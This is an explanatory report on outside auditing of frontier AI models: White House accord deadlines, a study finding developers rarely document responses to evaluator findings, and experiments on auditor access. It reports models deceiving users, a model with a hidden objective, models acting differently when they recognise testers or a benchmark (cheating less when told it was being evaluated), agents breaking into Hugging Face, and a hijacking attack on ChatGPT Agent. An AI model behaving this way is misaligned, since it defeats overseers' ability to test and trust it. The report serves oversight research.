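The accord originally had no dates. On 3 December the companies agreed on dates with the Super Intelligence Force, a government task force chaired by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Semafor reported them first, and the White House published them that evening. Stan (2026) lists them in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

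| What each company has to do | By |
|---|---|
| Set up a team of its own staff to watch over the safety of its models | 31 December 2026 |
| Appoint an outside auditor | 31 December 2026 |
| Announce a plan, with dates, for technical safety controls | 31 December 2026 |
| Adopt minimum standards of its own for those controls | 31 January 2027 |
| Aim to convene independent directors to check compliance | 31 January 2027 |

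The accord is much easier to check than the 2023 commitments because it sets dates. On 1 January, journalists or anyone else can ask Meta or Nvidia whether it has hired an auditor, and a company that hasn't will have to explain why or refuse to answer.

Oddly, though, the companies have to hire an auditor a month before their minimum standards are due. An auditor that starts early could point out when a draft standard is too vague to test. But an auditor that ends up writing the standard will later be checking its own work, one of the conflicts Desai warned about. Each company also sets its own internal standards, so it could make the audit easier by promising less. Illinois's law has a similar weakness, but it at least lists subjects that every company's framework must cover.

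The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. A company could meet its own deadline by signing a contract on 31 December, even if the auditor reported in 2028. The board committee might meet in January to review compliance before the auditor has examined anything, and the companies have agreed only to "aim" for that meeting. None of the five items requires a company to publish the auditor's report or give it to the government.

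It is also unclear whether a company could count an arrangement it already has. The accord, as Desai describes it, accepts either auditors or evaluators, while the December list has only "an external auditor". OpenAI has presented its embedded pilots as part of keeping its commitments under the accord. But Transluce will study how well OpenAI's alignment tests work, and Apollo will look for models that undermine control. Neither project is designed to establish whether OpenAI as a company follows the minimum standards, which aren't due until the end of January.

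## Whether developers act on what outside evaluators find

The companies that signed the White House accord have until 31 December 2026 to appoint an outside auditor, but they have not agreed to a deadline for fixing what the auditor finds. Outsiders have been publishing findings about frontier models for more than three years, and *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* examines what developers did with those findings. The paper, by Stephen Casper, Kunal Singh, Max Kamachee and Jonas Raedler, was published on 18 November 2026 by the Belfer Center, a research centre for science and international affairs at Harvard.

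The four researchers identified 179 findings of significant risk. They found no public record of a specific and proportionate response by the company to 154 of them (86%).

### From 449 reports to 179 risks

Casper and colleagues started with 449 evaluation reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations published between March 2023, when GPT-4 was released, and August 2026. They counted 1,120 distinct findings about frontier models in them.

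They then kept only adverse results from actual tests. Each result had to concern a model or developer that readers could identify and point to a credible hazard by the standards of developers' own published safety frameworks. For example, they would keep a government institute's finding that a named model helps beginners work with a dangerous virus. They would drop the same finding about an unnamed model, because nobody could look up what its developer did next. They would also drop a recommendation that companies disclose more about their training data, since it isn't a test result.

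| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Evaluation reports | 449 |
| Distinct findings about frontier models | 1,120 |
| Adverse findings about an identifiable model or developer | 211 |
| Findings that also met the criteria for significant risk | 179 |
| Significant risks without a qualifying company response | 154 |

The researchers set the criteria for significant risk in advance, so they couldn't change the criteria after seeing which findings developers had responded to. Using the developers' own frameworks was also fair, because the developers had already said that hazards of this kind mattered to them.

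Using safety frameworks to decide which risks count as significant narrows the study. These frameworks mostly deal with catastrophic misuse and loss of control, so evidence that a model favours male job applicants would probably not have qualified. The significant risks make up 16% of all the findings, so the result does not show that companies ignore 86% of what outsiders tell them.

### What counted as a response

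A response counted as specific only if it included a particular mitigation, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access. A general promise to keep improving safety would not count.

It also had to be proportionate to the risk, the condition that leaves the most room for judgement. If a company learned that its model could help someone make a weapon and added a sentence to its terms of use, the response would be specific, but few people would call it proportionate.

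Finally, the company itself had to document the mitigation publicly and attribute it explicitly. A finding still counted as unanswered if an evaluator heard privately that a fix was in place, or if outsiders noticed that an attack had stopped working.

The researchers also looked for effects on policy, this time across all 211 adverse findings. They documented uptake for 40, or 19%, and only one case involved binding action. A single binding case is about what one would expect, since governments had mostly chosen to rely on voluntary agreements and few authorities had much binding power over models in those years. The European Commission could not fine developers under the AI Act until 2 August 2026, in the study's last month, and the American and British testing teams depend on developers' cooperation.

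### What the 86% leaves open

The study does not count a fix if the company made it without telling anyone, or announced it without crediting the person who found the flaw. If developers quietly dealt with half of the 154 findings, 77 of the 179 risks, or 43%, would remain. If they quietly dealt with all 154, none would remain, but the study's figure would still be 86%. The figure could also be too low, because a company that documents a safeguard may be wrong about whether it works.

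Developers can have good reasons not to say how they responded to a finding. Anthropic wrote in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it can't publish everything relevant to its safety work, because some of it could help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive. Attackers would learn what they have to get around if a developer described a new filter in detail. But a developer can say that it acted on a particular group's finding without describing what it did, so secrecy is a better explanation for leaving out details than for not crediting the group.

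Other explanations are more mundane. Developers replace their models every few months, and a new model may resist an old attack for reasons nobody could trace to one report. Several groups may have found the same weakness. When the study came out, developers had also had less than three months to respond to findings from August 2026.

The sample leaves out findings that evaluators gave companies in confidence and never published. ARC did its early tests of GPT-4 under non-disclosure agreements, for example. If developers act fastest on private warnings received before a launch, the published findings will make them look less responsive than they are. It is equally possible that private warnings are the easiest to ignore because nobody else can read them.

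No developer appears to have replied publicly to the study. OpenAI has described its outside testing in general terms. The testing includes evaluations of areas such as biosecurity, reviews of OpenAI's methods, and sessions in which specialists try the model on tasks from their field. OpenAI says this work protects against blind spots. That may well be true, but a direct answer to the study would list each finding about OpenAI's models, what the company did about it, and when.

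The figure does measure how much the public can find out. A hospital that reads about a dangerous failure in the model it uses usually cannot tell whether the failure is still there. This would be a serious problem even if developers had fixed all 154.

### A flaw that OpenAI fixed in a day

One of the clearest documented fixes followed a finding by the US government's testing centre. In July 2025 OpenAI launched ChatGPT Agent, which browses websites and carries out tasks on a virtual computer. The centre found two security flaws in it. An attacker who combined them with a hijacking attack on the model could have controlled the computer systems the agent was using and impersonated the user on websites where they were logged in. The attack worked about half the time. OpenAI reported in September 2025 that it had fixed the flaws within one business day of hearing about them, and it credited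 the centre.

This seems to meet every condition in the Belfer Center's definition. OpenAI fixed the specific vulnerability, which was a proportionate response, and said publicly who had found it.

The finding was also unusually easy to act on, because engineers can patch a software flaw without making the product worse, and testers can repeat the attack to check the patch. If an evaluator reports that a model gives beginners too much help with biology, the developer may have to retrain it and accept that it will refuse some legitimate students. Even then, someone may get the same help by rewording the request. EFF made much the same objection about GPT-2 in 2019.

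### Whether the evidence is good enough to act on

A developer may also do nothing because it doesn't believe the finding, and evaluators often leave out information that would make their findings more credible. In *Audit Cards* (2025), Staufer, Yang, Reuel and Casper found that most evaluation reports omitted the auditors' backgrounds, their conflicts of interest, and the level and type of access they had. They proposed that every report carry a card with this information, along with the scope and methods of the test, how the auditors protected its integrity, and who reviewed it.

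Outside evaluators often get poor access to the model. Casper and colleagues argued in 2024 that black-box access is insufficient for a rigorous audit. An auditor who can only send prompts can find a problem only by happening to send one that triggers it. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) describes an auditing game in which Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) tested this on a model with a hidden objective. A team with the model's weights and training data uncovered the objective, while a team with only API access did not. But Goyal, Cen and Ho also cite a comparison in which lie detectors with access to a model's internals did only slightly better than those without it.

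Goyal and colleagues tested whether more data or computing power could make up for an auditor's limited access. They simulated audits by training small neural networks, called probes, to do the auditor's job. For each of three kinds of audit, they varied how much of the audited model the probe could access, how many queries it could use and how large it was, and ran each combination 64 times.

#### Measuring bias

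In the simplest audit, the probe had to estimate how differently a model treats two groups. The fairness gap is the difference between the model's average predictions for them:

Fairness gap = |average prediction for group A − average prediction for group B|

If a hiring model gives men an average score of 0.60 and women 0.45, the gap is 0.15. The researchers trained 1,650 small models on artificial data, with gaps of many sizes, and checked how far off the probe's estimates were.

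More queries reduced the average error by 0.04 to 0.10 when the probe was reasonably large, while seeing inside the model reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03. This makes sense because the gap is in the model's outputs, and an auditor mainly needs enough of them to calculate a good average. New York City's bias auditors had trouble getting complete applicant data, and this evidence suggests that seeing inside the software would have helped them little.

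#### Catching a dishonest developer

In another audit, the developer sometimes cheated by returning the model's answer for a different person from the one whose details the auditor had sent. To make the switch hard to spot, the researchers chose a similar person for whom the model gave the opposite answer with about the same confidence.

On the scale used to score the probes, 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A score of 0.9 means that, given one honest and one dishonest answer at random, the auditor rates the dishonest one as more suspicious nine times out of ten. A probe with access to only the model's yes-or-no predictions scored about 0.5, regardless of how many queries or how much computing power it had. On average, access to the raw score behind each prediction added 0.08, the model's last internal layer added another 0.06 and its first internal layer 0.05. The middle layer added almost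 nothing.

An auditor who suspects the developer of tampering therefore can't make up for poor access by querying the model more. A developer that wanted to cheat would have good reason to offer unlimited queries but no other access.

#### Detecting lies

The last audit used four real language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters. The researchers took transcripts in which a model was instructed either to answer truthfully or to deceive the user, and tested whether the probe could identify the lies without access to those instructions.

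| What the probe could see | 100 transcripts | 3,000 transcripts |
|---|---|---|
| Text and word probabilities | about 0.73 | 0.90 |
| The same, plus one internal layer | 0.92 | 0.98 |

A little access to the model's internals helped more than thirty times as much data did. Adding layers beyond the one nearest the output raised scores by 0.01 or less on average, so for this job a developer could withhold most of the internals without weakening the audit much. But the benefit varied between models. On text alone, probes scored 0.78 for Mistral's model and 0.91 for Google's Gemma, so an access rule based on one model may be wrong for another.

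The probes did much worse on kinds of lies they were not trained on. With full access and the most data, the average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67. For one kind, in which a model changes its answer because the user has stated a harmful purpose, probes for two of the models did no better than guessing. More training data usually made this slightly worse, probably because the probes had learned features specific to one kind of lie. Auditors won't know beforehand how a model might deceive them, so 0.67 is the more relevant score.

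Two of these experiments used tiny models with five input features, and the lie-detection experiment used a single benchmark and open models much smaller than the most capable ones. A better-designed probe might also get more out of the same resources. The results still show that an access requirement should depend on the question the audit is meant to answer, because a law that gives every auditor the same access will be needlessly intrusive for some audits and useless for others.

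The study also measures only access to a model, and much of what auditors need isn't in the model. The mathematician Maurice Chiodo, who says he has audited about 30 AI companies, told Krywko in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that a million documents are as useless to an auditor as none, and that auditors mainly need access to people. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the agent that hacked Hugging Face, because that incident happened much earlier in development.

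Giving outside evaluators more access also creates security risks, which the experiments don't measure. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, warns of theft, tampering and weaponisation by adversaries, and offers a matrix for matching security precautions to the level of access. If an outside group holds a frontier model's weights, thieves have one more place to steal them from. Goyal and colleagues suggest that, at least for lie detection, an auditor might get most of the benefit of having the weights with much less access.

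### When a model recognises the tester

Even an auditor with good access may see behaviour that ordinary users don't. In August 2026 the evaluation organisation Transluce published an experiment on what Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues call user awareness. They gave models the same tasks but changed who seemed to be asking.

Some software, such as Claude Code, routinely shows the model the email address on the user's account. The researchers made up accounts for 280 people in four groups of 70: well-known people in AI, unknown people with the same employers, celebrities from other fields, and members of the general public. They had Claude predict its own behaviour in a dilemma, estimate its chance of solving a hard problem, grade an answer, and respond to borderline requests.

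For well-known AI figures, Claude was on average 1.4 percentage points less confident that it would act as it had said, and 1.5 points less confident about hard problems. It also graded answers an average of 0.11 points lower on a 10-point scale. Differences this small would rarely overturn a finding.

The differences were much larger for particular people. When the user was Amanda Askell, who leads the training of Claude's character, Claude was 7.3 points less likely to treat a borderline request as suspicious and gave substantive help 8.1 points more often. When the user was the linguist Emily Bender, Claude was 14 points more likely to treat such a request as suspicious and gave substantive help 13 points less often. Two evaluators could run the same test of a model's safeguards and get noticeably different results because of the names on their accounts.

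The effect also appeared in models other than Claude. Of 24 models from six families, 22 expressed less confidence to Askell than to an ordinary user, and the difference was statistically significant for 16. The names with the largest effect differed between models. In a full run on the Chinese model GLM-5.2, the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky produced the largest overall shift and Askell ranked 45th.

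Auditors once had some chance of noticing this by reading a model's written reasoning. GLM-4.6 mentioned the user's identity in 64% of cases and Claude Opus 4.5 in 30%, but the latest GPT and Claude models did so in under 3%, even though the behaviour had not gone away. Gemini 3.5 Flash, at 63%, was an exception. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, told Krywko that the field doesn't really know how to solve this.

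Evaluators could at least use accounts that look like an ordinary customer's. This may be difficult for embedded evaluators, since they work on company systems where a model could easily identify them. Models also treated unknown people with an AI company's email address differently, though the difference was smaller than for famous people.

A model may also recognise that it is being tested, which is called evaluation awareness. O'Brien's *Evaluation Awareness* explains that a model can respond by hiding what it is capable of or by behaving better than it otherwise would. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, the pseudonymous researcher peralice (2026) put Anthropic's Fable 5.2 in an environment that tempted it to cheat. It cheated in 34% of attempts. After peralice added one line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour, the rate fell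 to 7%. With the previous version, Fable 5.1, the same line had lowered the rate only from 57% to 53%. This was a couple of days' work on one environment, and peralice calls it very tentative.

Cheema (2026) reports in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that, in Anthropic's audit of Claude Mythos 5.2, awareness of the test shaped a substantive choice in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. Cheema complains that Anthropic offers little or no estimate of how this awareness changed the model's behaviour. Without one, readers can't tell how much to discount the good results.

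It can be hard to tell whether a developer has acted on a finding. If a model passes an old test after a fix, the flaw may be gone, or the model may have recognised the test, so the evaluator needs new tests as well as the old ones. OpenAI points out in its advice on third-party evaluations that the surrounding software can also change the result, since it determines which tools a model has and how it recovers from mistakes. A developer that fails to reproduce an outsider's finding may have used a different set-up, so evaluators who want a response would do well to share theirs.

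### What other industries require

The Belfer Center's study compares third-party AI evaluators with oversight bodies for food, drugs, energy, transport and finance. In those industries, formal rules govern what inspectors may see, how a company must respond, and who checks afterwards. Casper and colleagues think similar rules for AI would make companies' responses more consistent.

| Industry | An established form of oversight | The nearest equivalent for frontier models |
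|---|---|---|
| Drugs | Independent review of trials, and tracking of side effects after approval | Voluntary government tests before release, and incident reports under some laws |
| Aviation | Independent certification of each aircraft type, and compulsory reporting of safety incidents | Outside evaluation under the EU code, with exceptions |
| Nuclear energy | Government inspectors stationed at every US plant | Embedded evaluators, by invitation |
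| Finance | Independent auditors who attest to a company's accounts | Illinois's yearly audits, from 2028 |

The argument for borrowing from these industries is about incentives. *The Watchtower Imperative* (2026) notes that aviation doesn't rely on a manufacturer's word that its aircraft is safe, and that financial audits exist because a company's incentives when reporting on itself conflict with what the market needs to know. An AI developer deciding whether its own model is safe to sell has much the same conflict. Brundage and colleagues had already observed that AI gets less rigorous outside scrutiny than consumer products, company accounts or food supply chains.

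Incident reporting is probably the easiest practice to copy from aviation. Aviation organisations have to report safety incidents and share the information with one another, so an airline can learn from a rival's close call. California's SB 53 did not require a report when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face because, as Goyal and colleagues explain, the law defines critical incidents narrowly, around death, injury and catastrophic risk from what a model does outside an evaluation. In the only outside investigation, three researchers examined seven questions agreed in advance, and OpenAI could redact any non-public information from their report.

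The comparison is weaker for the tests themselves. According to *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026), AI capabilities change so quickly that what an audit before release has to test keeps changing, and people disagree more about what to measure than about the endpoint of a clinical trial or a standard of airworthiness. Unlike an inspector who finds a crack in an aircraft wing, an AI evaluator may have to persuade the developer that a finding matters and consider whether the model behaves differently during tests.

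Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, traces the idea of embedded evaluators to resident nuclear inspectors. But evaluators without an inspector's legal powers depend on the company's goodwill both for access and for a response to their findings.

None of these differences justifies letting developers ignore a finding. A company that thinks a test was badly designed can say so in writing, and readers can judge the argument. Charnock and colleagues suggest that developers publish a response to each assessment, stating which recommendations they will adopt, who is responsible and by when, and then publish progress updates. This would require little of developers, but they would be reporting on their own fixes.

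*Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) describes a stricter version for the kind of auditor that California's SB 813 will recognise. The company would document what it did about each problem and why, and send this to the auditor and to the body that oversees auditors. The auditor would then retest the model to see whether the correction works where people use the model and whether it has broken anything related.

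The proposal also addresses the objection that publishing flaws helps attackers. The company and the oversight body would get the full report, including the confidential parts, while a business that uses the model would get only the findings relevant to its own system. A hospital could then learn whether the failure it had read about was still there, without anyone publishing instructions for causing it.
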